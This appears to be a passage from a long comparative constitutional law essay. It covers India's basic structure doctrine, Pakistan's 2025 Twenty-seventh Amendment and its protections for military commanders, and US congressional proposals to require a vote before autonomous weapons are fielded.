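In *I. R. Coelho v State of Tamil Nadu* (2007), nine Supreme Court judges unanimously held that courts can review whether any law added to the Ninth Schedule after the date of the *Kesavananda* judgment damages the basic structure (Ambwani 2007, *Case study on I.R. Coelho*). Parliament can therefore no longer place a statute beyond review by moving it into the constitution.

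### The appointments commission

The most contested use of the doctrine concerned the appointment of judges. Under the constitution, the president appoints them after consulting the chief justice. In 1993 the Supreme Court ruled that "consultation" means the senior judges' opinion prevails, and since then a group of them called the collegium has in effect chosen new members of the higher courts.

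In August 2014 Parliament passed the 99th Amendment to replace the collegium with a commission of six. Three were to be the chief justice and the next two most senior judges. The others were the law minister and two "eminent persons" chosen by the prime minister, the chief justice and the leader of the opposition. Under the accompanying statute, any two members could block a candidate. No member of either house voted against the amendment, and more than half of the state legislatures ratified it.

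In October 2015 the Supreme Court voted four to one to strike down the Ninety-ninth Amendment, which had replaced the collegium of senior judges with a commission for judicial appointments. The majority reasoned that judicial independence is a basic feature of the constitution and requires judges to have the decisive say in appointments, whereas two non-judges on the commission could block a candidate backed by its three judges. The collegium resumed its work. Justice Jasti Chelameswar, dissenting, agreed that judicial independence is basic but denied that the judges' primacy in appointments is the only way to secure it.

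Chelameswar was right. The constitution's text gives judges a right to be consulted, and the primacy that the majority protected came from the court's own 1993 decision. Many democracies with independent courts, such as Germany, let politicians take part in choosing judges. A more cautious court could have struck down the two-member veto, which let the law minister and one ally stall every appointment, and left Parliament to repair the rest. But the majority had reasons to distrust governments. In 1973 and 1977, ministers used their control over promotion to punish judges who had ruled against them.

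### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that the doctrine has no basis in the constitution's text. Germany's drafters adopted their eternity clause in May 1949, six months before India's constituent assembly finished its work, so the assembly could have copied it. Defenders rely on the meaning of "amend" and on the constitution's structure. According to the Infosys Prize, the legal scholar Sudhir Krishnaswamy's defence also traces the doctrine's roots to the constituent assembly's debates. These arguments make some limit on amendment plausible, but they do less to justify protecting particular features such as federalism or secularism, which a country could give up and still be a recognisable democracy.

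A second complaint is that judges choose which principles are protected. Jagran Josh's survey shows the court adding principles over four decades, from judicial review to the independence of the judiciary. *Minerva Mills* shows how uncertain the test can be. Another part of the 42nd Amendment had extended Article 31C to laws serving any of the constitution's social and economic goals, known as the directive principles. Four judges held that this destroyed the balance between those goals and individual rights. Bhagwati thought it strengthened the basic structure, because rights mean little to people in extreme poverty. Defenders usually reply that courts interpret vague terms such as "equality" all the time, and that a fixed list would show a hostile majority exactly which changes it could make. Judges have also used the doctrine sparingly. By the end of 2023, courts had struck down all or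 part of fewer than ten of Parliament's 106 amendments.

Nearly all of the provisions struck down had restricted the courts by shielding laws from review, removing disputes from judges or changing who appoints judges. This supports the charge that the court protects itself. The defence is that someone outside the legislature must enforce limits on it, and that the parts of the 39th and 42nd Amendments that excluded the courts were attempts to remove that enforcer. This is a good answer for those two amendments but a poor one for the appointments commission, which would have left every power of review in place.

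The doctrine also faces a democratic objection. If two-thirds of both houses and half of the states agree on a change and a court strikes it down, voters who still support it have no lawful way to overcome the judgment short of making a new constitution, and the Indian constitution has no procedure for that. A 1978 proposal to allow referendums would have met this objection, but it failed. H. M. Seervai, who argued Kerala's case against the doctrine in 1973, came to support the doctrine after the emergency, which suggests that experience persuaded some lawyers more than the constitution's text did.

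Politicians have recently revived these arguments. Jagdeep Dhankhar, then India's vice-president, said in 2023 that he could not accept *Kesavananda*, and in April 2025 that the constitution recognises no authority above Parliament. In August 2025 the government introduced a bill to remove prime ministers, chief ministers and other ministers from office after thirty days in custody on serious charges, even without a conviction. Opposition members argued that it breached the basic structure by letting investigators bring down elected governments. The Lok Sabha sent the bill to a joint committee.

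For now, the two-thirds majority required to amend the constitution limits the government more than the doctrine does. The governing coalition won 293 of the 543 seats in the Lok Sabha in 2024, and it needs 362 votes if every member takes part. Mohan (2026), in *Key Constitution Amendment Bills since 2014*, reports that amendment bills are now harder to pass in both houses. The judges show no sign of retreating from the doctrine. In December 2026, Chief Justice Surya Kant said in a lecture that fundamental rights do not depend on the preferences of electoral majorities (Hindustan Times, *Fundamental rights do not depend on preferences of electoral majority*, 2026).

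### Would control of the armed forces count?

No Indian court has decided whether legislative control of the armed forces is a basic feature. The constitution gives supreme command to the president, who acts on ministers' advice, and requires that law regulate its exercise. Ministers can send troops abroad or fight a war without a vote in Parliament. Parliament's control consists of its powers to legislate on the forces, vote on money each year and dismiss the government.

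India requires parliamentary consent for emergency powers. In 1975 both houses had to approve a proclamation only once, and it then lasted until the government revoked it. Since the 44th Amendment of 1978, each house must approve a proclamation within a month, by the majority required for a constitutional amendment, and renew it every six months by the same majority, or it expires. The Lok Sabha can end an emergency by a simple majority. These rules control the legal powers that come with an emergency but not the use of troops. India fought Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 without proclaiming an emergency.

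Bhagwati's opinion in *Minerva Mills* is the best authority for treating control of armed force as part of the constitution's basic structure. He described the constitution as a structure of checks and balances in which every organ, including the executive, has limited powers, and held that no authority can be the sole judge of its own power. Khanna's 1973 examples also support this view, since a prime minister with permanent army funding and no duty to answer to Parliament would be close to the dictatorship he had in mind. The courts would very probably strike down an amendment that created such an office.

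A narrower rule requiring a vote before each deployment would have a much weaker claim to protection. India has been a parliamentary democracy since 1950 without such a rule, so a court could hardly hold that removing it would destroy the constitution's identity. If Parliament had added the rule by amendment, repealing it would only restore the earlier constitution. If Parliament had passed it as an ordinary statute, a simple majority could repeal it. The doctrine would not normally apply to that repeal, because the court has held that the doctrine covers amendments and not ordinary laws.

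Bhagwati was also cautious about security decisions. He held that a court can set aside a proclamation of emergency if the government acted in bad faith or on irrelevant grounds, but cannot decide whether the threat was serious enough. He acknowledged that even this limited challenge would usually fail because the facts behind the decision would be secret. In 1997, the court upheld a statute giving soldiers special powers in areas of unrest, but insisted that the army may assist the civil authorities, not replace them, and that the government must review each declaration of unrest at least every six months. The judges left that review to the executive and did not require a vote of any legislature.

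## Pakistan, 2015–2026: a parliament that ended review of its own amendments

Since 1985 Pakistan's constitution has contained almost the same two clauses that the Indian Supreme Court struck down in *Minerva Mills*. Article 239(5) barred anyone from questioning a constitutional amendment in any court, and Article 239(6) gave Parliament a power to amend with "no limitation whatever". General Zia-ul-Haq, who had seized power in a coup, inserted both clauses by presidential order, and Parliament confirmed them later that year. The clauses did not change the rule that an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the total membership of each house.

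### The power that judges claimed in 2015

In 2010 the Eighteenth Amendment gave a judicial commission and a parliamentary committee control over the appointment of senior judges. Bar associations challenged it. The Supreme Court put off a ruling and, without claiming any power over amendments, sent the appointment rules back to Parliament with suggestions. Parliament accepted some of them, raising the number of senior Supreme Court judges sitting on the commission with the chief justice from two to four and requiring the committee to give reasons for rejecting a candidate. It did not accept the proposal that the commission could insist on its choice.

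The Twenty-first Amendment followed in January 2015, after gunmen killed more than 130 children at an army-run school in Peshawar. It let military courts, for two years, try civilians accused of terrorism who belonged to groups "using the name of religion or a sect". All seventeen judges of the Supreme Court of Pakistan heard the challenges to both amendments together in *District Bar Association, Rawalpindi v. Federation of Pakistan* (2015).

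Mir, in *Saying not what the Constitution is ... but what it should be*, counts thirteen judges who held that the court could strike down an amendment that repealed or substantively altered the constitution's "salient features". Eight of the thirteen thought that the challenged amendments did neither, and five would have struck down parts of them. The other four judges denied that the court had any such power, so twelve judges in all dismissed the petitions.

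Justice Azmat Saeed, writing for the group of eight, held that clauses (5) and (6) did not let Parliament destroy a salient feature of the constitution. His argument was much the same as Khanna's in India. He counted democracy, parliamentary government and the independence of the judiciary among the salient features and saw no need to complete the list. Justices Khawaja and Isa rejected the Indian doctrine as foreign and found the limits in the constitution's preamble. Isa also relied on the wording of clause (5), which mentioned only "any court". He argued that the constitution names the Supreme Court where it excludes that court.

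The four judges who denied the power included the chief justice, Nasir-ul-Mulk. Justice Saqib Nisar wrote that elected representatives should decide how the country is governed, and that judicial independence in Pakistan owed more to a democratic movement against a military ruler than to any judgment. Justice Asif Khosa asked why the Supreme Court should hold future generations to the wishes of a past one. He warned that if judges upset the constitutional balance by striking down amendments, they might claim the last word but "parliament may have the last laugh" (quoted in Dawn's *Basic structure, again*, 2024).

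The dissenters had the stronger argument on text and precedent. The majority relied on a case in which the court had let General Pervez Musharraf amend the constitution after his 1999 coup, provided he left its salient features intact. Mir objects that a limit imposed on a dictator does not define the powers of an elected parliament. In a later case, the court had treated the salient features as a description of the constitution and said that a parliament that altered them would face political consequences, not legal ones.

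Khosa's argument is weaker in assuming that an amendment passed by Parliament expresses a change of mind among the people. Some amendments do, but a government can also assemble two-thirds of the members when voters have not changed their minds.

### Five days in November 2025

The Supreme Court never used the power it had claimed. In October 2024 the Twenty-sixth Amendment moved constitutional cases to special benches inside the court. It also let a reconstituted Judicial Commission, in which judges no longer had a majority, choose the judges for those benches. The Twenty-seventh Amendment went much further a year later, and Parliament passed it in less than a week.

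The cabinet approved the bill on Saturday 8 November 2025, with Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif joining remotely from Baku. Zainab Malik's *Shifting the Scales* (2025) reports that the law minister introduced it in the Senate the same day, but Chatham House's *Pakistan's 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) gives the date as 10 November. Senators received a revised draft on the 10th and passed it that evening with 64 votes, exactly two-thirds of the 96 seats. The government coalition lacked a two-thirds majority, but some independents and opposition members voted with it. Other opposition senators tore up their copies and walked out before the vote.

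The National Assembly, where the coalition had a comfortable two-thirds majority, received the bill on the 11th and passed it with changes on the 12th while the opposition boycotted the vote. The Senate approved the changed text on the 13th, and President Asif Ali Zardari signed it that day. Many members said they had not seen the full draft before the government introduced it.

### The new Article 239(5)

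The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) replaces clause (5). The new clause applies notwithstanding anything in the constitution "and any judgment of any court", and provides that "no court shall have jurisdiction to call in question any amendment to the Constitution". Clause (6) is unchanged. The reference to judgments can only mean the 2015 decision, since no other judgment restricted Parliament.

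Logically, the new clause adds little to the old one. If the judges of 2015 were right that the amending power is limited, the new clause is void for the reason given in *Minerva Mills*. If the four dissenters were right, the old clause already barred the courts from reviewing amendments. Isa's argument also still applies, because the new wording does not name the Supreme Court either.

The clause excludes review "on any ground whatsoever", so it also shields breaches of procedure, as Bhagwati had noted of its Indian counterpart. No court could enforce the two-thirds rule, or Article 239(4), which forbids Parliament to alter a province's boundaries without the consent of two-thirds of that province's assembly. These manner-and-form rules remain in the constitution, but compliance depends on the presiding officers of the two houses.

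### A new court to hear the objections

The 2015 petitions had reached the Supreme Court under Article 184(3), which let it hear fundamental rights cases directly. The Twenty-seventh Amendment deleted Article 184 and created a Federal Constitutional Court. It transferred the pending constitutional cases to the new court and made the new court's decisions binding on every other court, including the Supreme Court.

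The Judicial Commission, on which five of the thirteen members are judges, recommends new members of the Federal Constitutional Court. But the president appointed the first members on the prime minister's advice, starting with the chief justice, who was chosen from among the Supreme Court's judges, and then the first batch of other judges, in consultation with that chief justice. The president also sets the number of judges until Parliament legislates. The provisos that allowed these first appointments were drafted to be deleted once used, so the current constitution contains only the commission procedure.

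Amin-ud-Din Khan became the new court's chief justice. Its judges may serve until 68, three years later than Supreme Court judges, but its chief justice may hold that post for at most three years. A Supreme Court judge who declines a seat on the new court counts as retired. The commission can also recommend moving a High Court judge to another province without the judge's consent, and a judge who refuses faces removal proceedings.

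South Africa's government had tried something similar in 1952 with its High Court of Parliament. The Appellate Division could strike that body down because it still heard the voters' case against it. In Pakistan, the old court lost its constitutional cases on the day the new one came into being. The Federal Constitutional Court is also much harder to dismiss as a sham, because its members are qualified judges and private citizens can apply to it. Its critics can object that the prime minister who promoted the amendment chose the judges who would hear any challenge to it.

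### What the courts have done

Two senior Supreme Court judges, Mansoor Ali Shah and Athar Minallah, resigned in protest on the day the amendment became law, and a judge of the Lahore High Court also resigned. Four judges of the Islamabad High Court tried to contest the transfer of their pending appeal to the new court, arguing that the amendment behind the transfer was invalid. Court officials refused to accept the petition and told them to file it in the Federal Constitutional Court. The Lahore High Court listed several other petitions for a hearing in November 2025.

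*SC can 'no longer strike down' legislation* (Hasnaat Malik, 2026) reports that in February 2026, in a dispute about a provincial sales tax, the new court held that the Supreme Court had lost the authority to strike down legislation on constitutional grounds. The judges held that only the new court now had that authority.

A month later, the court decided that the Supreme Court's earlier judgments have great persuasive value but do not bind it. The case was about a marriage between a Muslim man and a Christian woman. According to Dawn's *Federal Constitutional Court asserts it is not bound by Supreme Court rulings* (2026), Justice Hasan Azhar Rizvi wrote that the court may depart from a judgment that is manifestly inconsistent with the constitution's text or that reflects "judicial overreach into legislative or executive domains". The four dissenters criticized the majority on both grounds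 in 2015. The marriage case did not concern constitutional amendments, but its reasoning gives the judges an easy way to set the 2015 decision aside.

In August 2026 a retired judge, Shabbar Raza Rizvi, tried to file a petition against the amendment in the Supreme Court. He argued that a constituent assembly had made the Supreme Court the country's highest court in 1973, and that the present Parliament was not such an assembly and could not change the constitution's basic features. Express News' *سپریم کورٹ میں ستائیسویں آئینی ترمیم کے خلاف درخواست* (2026) reports that the registrar's office refused to accept the petition and directed him to the Federal Constitutional Court, as it had with an earlier petition. The refusals did not decide whether the amendment is valid.

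A petitioner who goes to the Federal Constitutional Court has to ask its judges to disregard the new clause (5), and perhaps to hold that their own court has no lawful existence. The judges could leave their court intact by striking down only that clause, or only the provisions on the armed forces. They would still have to be willing to rule against the government that had appointed them no more than a year or two earlier.

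### The government's case

The government defended the amendment mainly as a way to reduce delay. The Supreme Court had 56,169 cases pending in October 2025, and ministers said that a specialised court would free it to hear ordinary appeals. Critics replied that the amendment did nothing for the lower courts, where some 2.3 million cases were waiting.

Ministers also accused the Supreme Court of overreach. At the new court's first anniversary ceremony, according to HeadTopics' *Azam Nazir Tarar Praises Federal Constitutional Court One Year Milestone*, the law minister complained that judges had used Article 184(3) to set food prices. He also asked how well the provinces had been represented on the bench that sent a former prime minister to his death. The new court is supposed to have equal numbers of judges from each province, although it can function without that balance.

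Some of this is fair. Germany and many other democracies have a separate constitutional court, and the two largest parties in the coalition had promised one long before in their Charter of Democracy. Even the Geneva-based International Commission of Jurists, which accused the government of "judicial capture" in a November 2026 report, accepted that the courts had needed reform. IANS's *Pakistan's top courts under executive control after 26th, 27th amendments* (2026) quotes the commission's secretary-general, who pointed to opaque appointments and courts that strayed into the work of other institutions.

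But the argument for a constitutional court does not explain why the prime minister had to choose its first judges when a commission for appointing judges already existed. Nor does it support the new clause (5), because a government that trusted its new court with constitutional questions had no need to exclude the most important ones.

### A commander with a president's protection

The amendment rewrote much of Article 243, which covers the command of the armed forces. The army chief now also serves as Chief of the Defence Forces, a new post above the heads of the navy and air force. The post of chairman of the joint chiefs of staff ended on 27 November 2025. The prime minister appoints the commander of the new National Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear arsenal, but must choose an army officer on the army chief's recommendation.

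Clauses (7) to (9) cover officers of five-star rank (field marshal, marshal of the air force or admiral of the fleet), who keep their rank and privileges and stay in uniform for life. "Being national heroes", they can lose office only on the grounds and by the procedure that Article 47 sets for removing a president. The grounds are incapacity, violation of the constitution or gross misconduct, and removal requires the votes of two-thirds of the total membership of both houses in a joint sitting.

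When the amendment passed, the two houses together had 432 members. Removing a field marshal therefore takes 288 votes, and 145 members can prevent it by voting no or not attending. The National Assembly can remove a prime minister without any charge, through a no-confidence vote by 169 of its 336 members. Imran Khan lost office in a no-confidence vote in 2022.

The gazetted text attaches this protection to five-star rank, though commentators usually attach it to the office. Chatham House, for example, describes a two-thirds majority as the requirement for removing the Chief of the Defence Forces. In 2025 the distinction made no difference, because Field Marshal Asim Munir, army chief since 2022, held the office and was the only five-star officer. Under a successor, it would matter, because a four-star general who became Chief of the Defence Forces would not have the protection, while a field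 marshal who had given up the command would keep it.

The cabinet can create this protection without a vote in either house, because clause (7) applies where "the Federal Government promotes" an officer to the rank. A government with a bare majority can therefore give a commander security of tenure that only a two-thirds vote of Parliament can remove. Munir received his promotion in May 2025, after a four-day conflict with India and six months before the rank carried these constitutional privileges.

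The meaning of "office" in these clauses is less clear. Under clause (10), the government decides a five-star officer's further duties when he completes the term of his command "under the law". An ordinary statute sets that term, and Chatham House calculates that Munir's new one lasts until 2030. A later majority might try to end his command by shortening the term. His lawyers would argue that this amounted to removal, much as Schreiner objected to the enlarged South African Senate. The Federal Constitutional Court would decide the dispute.

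Clause (9) gives five-star officers the president's immunity, which the same amendment extended to a lifetime bar on criminal proceedings. The amendment also added the new Federal Constitutional Court to the list of courts that may not validate an act of high treason, such as a military coup. On the face of the text, however, no court may try a field marshal for leading a coup. In 2019 a special court convicted Musharraf in his absence of high treason, when he was a retired four-star general.

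The government justified the new command as a modernisation, and a single commander for three services is fairly common. A better but uncomfortable argument for protecting the commander from dismissal is that dismissals have been dangerous in Pakistan. In October 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tried to replace Musharraf as army chief, and the army overthrew him the same day. A commander who cannot easily be dismissed has less reason to strike first. But this protection makes a coup less likely by giving up the power Sharif tried to use.

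### Entrenchment in the commander's favour

In the earlier cases, legislators and constitution-makers used special majorities to protect a chamber, a group of voters or a legislature's own powers, whereas Pakistan's Parliament used one to protect a commander from Parliament itself. The amendment does not bind later parliaments absolutely, because two-thirds of each house could repeal it, and the new clause (5) would stop judges from interfering with the repeal. But an ordinary majority, which is what most governments and oppositions have, cannot repeal it.

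Some of the amendment's supporters have since had second thoughts, including Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, the president's son and leader of the Pakistan People's Party, who backed it in 2025. Hasnaat Malik's *Bilawal's speech raises more questions about FCC* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he described the amendment as the product of a "brute majority". He also spoke of pressure during the voting. A prime ministerial adviser replied that these remarks could count against him, according to The Express Tribune's *Bilawal's statement on constitutional amendment could lead to 'disqualification', says Sanaullah* (2026). His party would need the support of two-thirds of both houses to undo the amendment it voted for.

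Suppose the drafters for the legislature of 100 members have entrenched its veto over AI-run units, so that repeal needs 67 votes. If 55 members vote against a deployment and the commander sends the units anyway, they cannot dismiss him if he has a field marshal's protection, because 34 loyal members are enough to keep him in command. The units are machines that will not refuse his orders, so dismissing him may be the only way to stop them, and the legislature would need the power to do it by a simple majority.

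## The United States: a vote of Congress before autonomous weapons are used

No American law requires Congress to approve an autonomous weapon before the armed forces use it. The main restraint is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review most such weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own. In 2026 several senators tried to put limits into a statute. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the strictest rule: most weapons that choose their own targets would be unlawful until Congress passed a law allowing them.

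### Gillibrand's ban and Slotkin's waiver

Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on 2 June. Section 6 forbids the Department of Defense to "develop, procure, field, or employ" an autonomous weapon, including one that a human supervises and can switch off. The bill exempts four groups of weapons:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected;
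- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire at objects and not at people;
- systems that intercept surface-to-air missiles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

Most of these exemptions follow categories that the Pentagon's directive already excuses from senior review. Congress does not vote on exempt weapons, but at least 30 days before fielding one, the Secretary of Defense must certify to the defence committees that it fits an exemption and meets conditions on testing, legal review and human control.

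For any other autonomous weapon, the secretary must ask Congress for approval. The request must include a classified annex that explains why weapons under closer human control could not do the job, where and against what the new weapon would operate, and how its use would comply with the law of war. The military may field the weapon only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which both houses pass and the president signs like any other bill. The approval lapses after three years unless Congress renews it.

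The bill also speeds up the vote. A committee that has not reported the resolution within 20 days loses control of it, and the Senate may then debate it for no more than ten hours and may not amend it. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, but a simple majority could pass this resolution, so approving a weapon would be easier than passing most laws. The bill gives House members no similar right to force a vote, so House leaders who opposed a weapon could keep the ban in place by leaving the resolution on the calendar.

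The resolution is carelessly drafted. It must name the weapon and its mission, but the only wording that qualifies for the fast procedure approves whatever the secretary described in a request of a certain date. Members could therefore approve a weapon whose limits appear only in the classified annex. The ban also covers only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones for more than twenty years.

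Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan had introduced the shorter *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March. It forbids the department to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It also bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", but does not define "appropriate".

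The secretary may waive the ban on autonomous weapons for a particular system for up to a year, and may renew the waiver any number of times. He must certify that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require it, and that the system goes against its commander's intent no more often than trained humans doing the same work. He must notify Congress within five days of issuing the waiver, but to stop him Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president could veto.

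Critics focused on the exceptions. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González said it was misleading to call Gillibrand's bill a prohibition, because an under secretary of defence could still approve other "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as support for lethal targeting. He thought the word "appropriate" in Slotkin's bill was a loophole that could make the bill meaningless, and he asked what the penalty would be for breaking either law. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association considered the exceptions strict, but conceded that the Pentagon would always find a way around Congress if determined to. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict said that when the stakes are this high, Congress should have to vote for a weapon rather than rely on waivers.

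González is right about targeting software, because Gillibrand's ban does not cover a weapon if a human approves each target, even after a few seconds' thought. His criticism does not apply to fully autonomous weapons, because under her bill no official could approve them without a vote of Congress.

### What the defence bill kept

Neither bill advanced on its own. Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reported that no other lawmaker had joined Gillibrand's bill, and that she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The defence bill's base text included Slotkin's language, and she took this as a sign of agreement between the parties, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

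The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft's provisions on autonomous weapons largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted them. It also reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the draft also contains Slotkin's three prohibitions without her waiver. Both accounts describe rules on human control, testing and records of failures, but neither mentions a vote of Congress on particular weapons.

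Without the waiver, the prohibition would be stricter on paper. But the department would still initially decide whether a weapon leaves enough room for human judgment, and Congress would not have to consent.

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive but let it decide most of the content. In the Senate, a motion to end debate on whether to take up the bill had failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and that both versions would expire unless Congress enacted a final bill before 3 January 2027. The negotiators were still at work later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

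Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control on 3 January. They could revive Gillibrand's proposal, but President Trump, who ordered the Pentagon in June to rewrite Directive 3000.09, could veto it.

### One Congress and the next

If Gillibrand's bill became law with an added clause requiring two-thirds of each house to repeal it, American courts would almost certainly still let a later Congress repeal it by ordinary majorities. They follow Blackstone's rule that a legislature cannot bind its successors.

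The leading early cases came from Ohio. In *Ohio Life Insurance & Trust Co. v Debolt*, from the Supreme Court's 1853 term, the company argued that earlier legislation limited the taxes Ohio could charge it. Chief Justice Taney wrote that no legislature can take from its successors the powers the people have entrusted to them, unless the constitution authorises it. The company lost, but the majority judges disagreed about the reasons, and Taney wrote only for himself and one colleague.

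An Ohio statute of 1846 made the town of Canfield the seat of a new county, to be "permanently established" there once the residents had given land and $5,000 for public buildings, which they did. In 1874 the legislature provided for the seat to move to Youngstown, and the residents claimed that the state had broken a contract. In *Newton v Commissioners* (1879), the Supreme Court held that there was no contract, and that the legislature could not have made one about a matter of government, because each legislature has the same power over such matters as the one before it.

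Both cases were about alleged bargains with a state, and neither legislature had required a special majority for repeal. The Supreme Court has still applied the principle to Congress. In *Dorsey v United States* (2012), it explained that a later Congress may repeal an earlier statute or exempt a new law from it, and may do so by implication if the new law's meaning is plain enough.

The rule has already weakened a law on the use of force. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorises them, with up to 30 more days for a safe withdrawal. Under the resolution, an appropriation counts as authorisation only if it expressly says so. In 1999 American aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days. The House had split 213 to 213 on a resolution to authorise the bombing, but Congress then passed an emergency appropriation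 that helped pay for it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in 2000 that this appropriation had authorised the campaign beyond the 60 days, because the Congress of 1973 could not dictate the words a later Congress must use. If Congress had funded a particular autonomous weapon, a president could similarly argue that the funding authorised its use despite an earlier ban.

### The case for letting a legislature bind its successors

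In *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), the law professors Posner and Vermeule argued that the courts should abandon the rule. They think no one has found a good justification for it in the Constitution, democratic theory or economics. Legislatures already shape their successors' choices when they set expiry dates, create agencies or borrow money, and in their view a clause that restricts repeal is no more objectionable. They accept that such a clause might be invalid for another reason, for instance if the Constitution requires majority voting.

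Their practical case is that a government sometimes does better if it can make a promise it cannot easily break. Lenders might charge less interest if repudiating the debt took a special majority. Members of Congress may agree that some military bases should close but expect to give in when their constituents complain, so they have reason to bind themselves in advance. A similar argument supports requiring a vote before autonomous weapons are used. Members who expect to yield to a president during a crisis could adopt that requirement beforehand and make it hard to drop.

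Both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons could use a power to entrench. In another of their examples, Congress tries to convince foreign adversaries that it is serious about building a stronger military by passing a large military budget that later Congresses can reduce only by a two-thirds vote. If that were valid, a bare majority could fund a force of autonomous weapons and stop a larger majority, short of two-thirds, from cutting it. The Constitution's two-year limit on army appropriations would prevent this only for the spending it covers.

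The law professors John C. Roberts (not the chief justice) and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in 2003 that entrenchment would let a majority go on governing after voters had removed it. They also argued that the Constitution already provides a way to bind future legislatures through amendment.

John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport gave a different reply the same year. They argued that a law that only a supermajority can repeal is fair only if it was passed by an equally large majority. New Zealand's parliament has the same rule in its standing orders. In Congress this condition would leave little use for an entrenching statute, because two-thirds of both houses can already override a president's veto and propose a constitutional amendment.

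The critics have the better argument on armed force, because a legislature that cannot reverse an earlier grant of power to the executive has in substance lost its control. Posner and Vermeule also take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law against a later legislature, so they claim less than their title suggests.

The Senate's 60-vote rule for ending debate gives a statute some protection against repeal. But each house makes its own rules, and the Senate used simple majorities in 2013 and 2017 to remove the 60-vote requirement for presidential nominations. A majority that wanted to repeal a ban on autonomous weapons could do the same for bills, or put the repeal in a defence bill that few senators want to block.

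### Why Congress cannot act alone

Many American laws once gave Congress a "legislative veto". Typically, the law let an official make a decision but allowed one or both houses to cancel it by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. Gillibrand's rule instead requires a law before the official can act.

The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation in 1974, under a power Congress had delegated to the Attorney General. In December 1975 the House cancelled the suspension for Chadha and five other people by a resolution passed without a recorded vote. The statute allowed either house to do this alone.

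The court held by seven votes to two that the House had acted unconstitutionally. Chief Justice Burger reasoned in three steps:

1. The House's resolution was a legislative act, because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress. Without it, Chadha would have stayed.
2. Article I of the Constitution requires a legislative act to pass both houses and go to the president, who may veto it.
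3. The Constitution lists the few cases in which one house may act alone, such as the Senate's approval of treaties, and this was not one of them.

Justice White's dissent pointed out that nearly 200 statutes contained similar clauses, which Congress had relied on to control the powers it delegated.

The War Powers Resolution contains a legislative veto that lets the two houses order the president to withdraw forces by a resolution he has not signed. After *Chadha*, most lawyers regard that clause as unenforceable. The Coons and Reed bill may have the same defect. As Just Security describes it, the bill would exempt certain weapons from review if the secretary found them safer than the alternatives and notified Congress, and Congress did not object. If an objection by a committee or a single house is enough to remove the exemption, that power to object is invalid under *Chadha*.

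A requirement of prior approval survives *Chadha* because it uses the ordinary legislative process. Under Gillibrand's bill, the ban is a law, and a resolution lifting it for a particular weapon would also have to pass both houses and go to the president. If the House never votes, the weapon stays banned, but the House has only declined to pass a bill, which changes no one's legal rights. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, suggested in a lecture published in 1984 that Congress could recover much of what it lost in *Chadha* by requiring such approval and committing itself to a quick vote.

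A president could still argue that the requirement interferes with his role as commander in chief. This argument is weak against a ban on buying or fielding a type of weapon, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and make rules for the armed forces. It is stronger if enemy forces are already attacking and the president wants to use a weapon the military has. Gillibrand's exemption for defensive systems covers some of those cases.

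### Giving the power away and getting it back

The president's signature makes a great difference to how hard it is to recover the power. Assume that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote, and leave aside the Senate's 60-vote rule:

| Step | House | Senate | President's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve one weapon | 218 | 51 | Needed |
| Repeal the approval rule | 218 | 51 | Needed |
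| Restore the rule with the president's support | 218 | 51 | Needed |
| Restore the rule over a veto | 290 | 67 | Not needed |

A president who wants the weapons will sign the repeal. If Congress later changes its mind, he can veto the bill that restores the requirement for a vote, and 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. The rule against binding successors does not prevent this, because the new Congress formally has all the power the old one had. But it can't use that power without the president or a two-thirds majority in both houses, so the repeal is entrenched for as long as presidents want to keep the weapons.

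The Democrats' victory in November 2026 shows how high the threshold is. By 12 November they had won at least 255 House seats, and they and their allies held at least 55 in the Senate. That left them 35 representatives and 12 senators short, although late results could narrow the gap slightly.

Congress has once reached the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto on war powers. It enacted the War Powers Resolution over President Nixon's veto in November 1973, by 284 votes to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate. Only 419 representatives voted, so 280 votes were enough in the House. Nixon was then deep in the Watergate scandal, and the United States had withdrawn its troops from Vietnam that year. Attempts to override more often fail. In 2019, both houses voted to end American support for the Saudi-led war in Yemen, but Trump vetoed the resolution. The Senate then voted 53 to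 45 to override him, 13 votes short of two-thirds.

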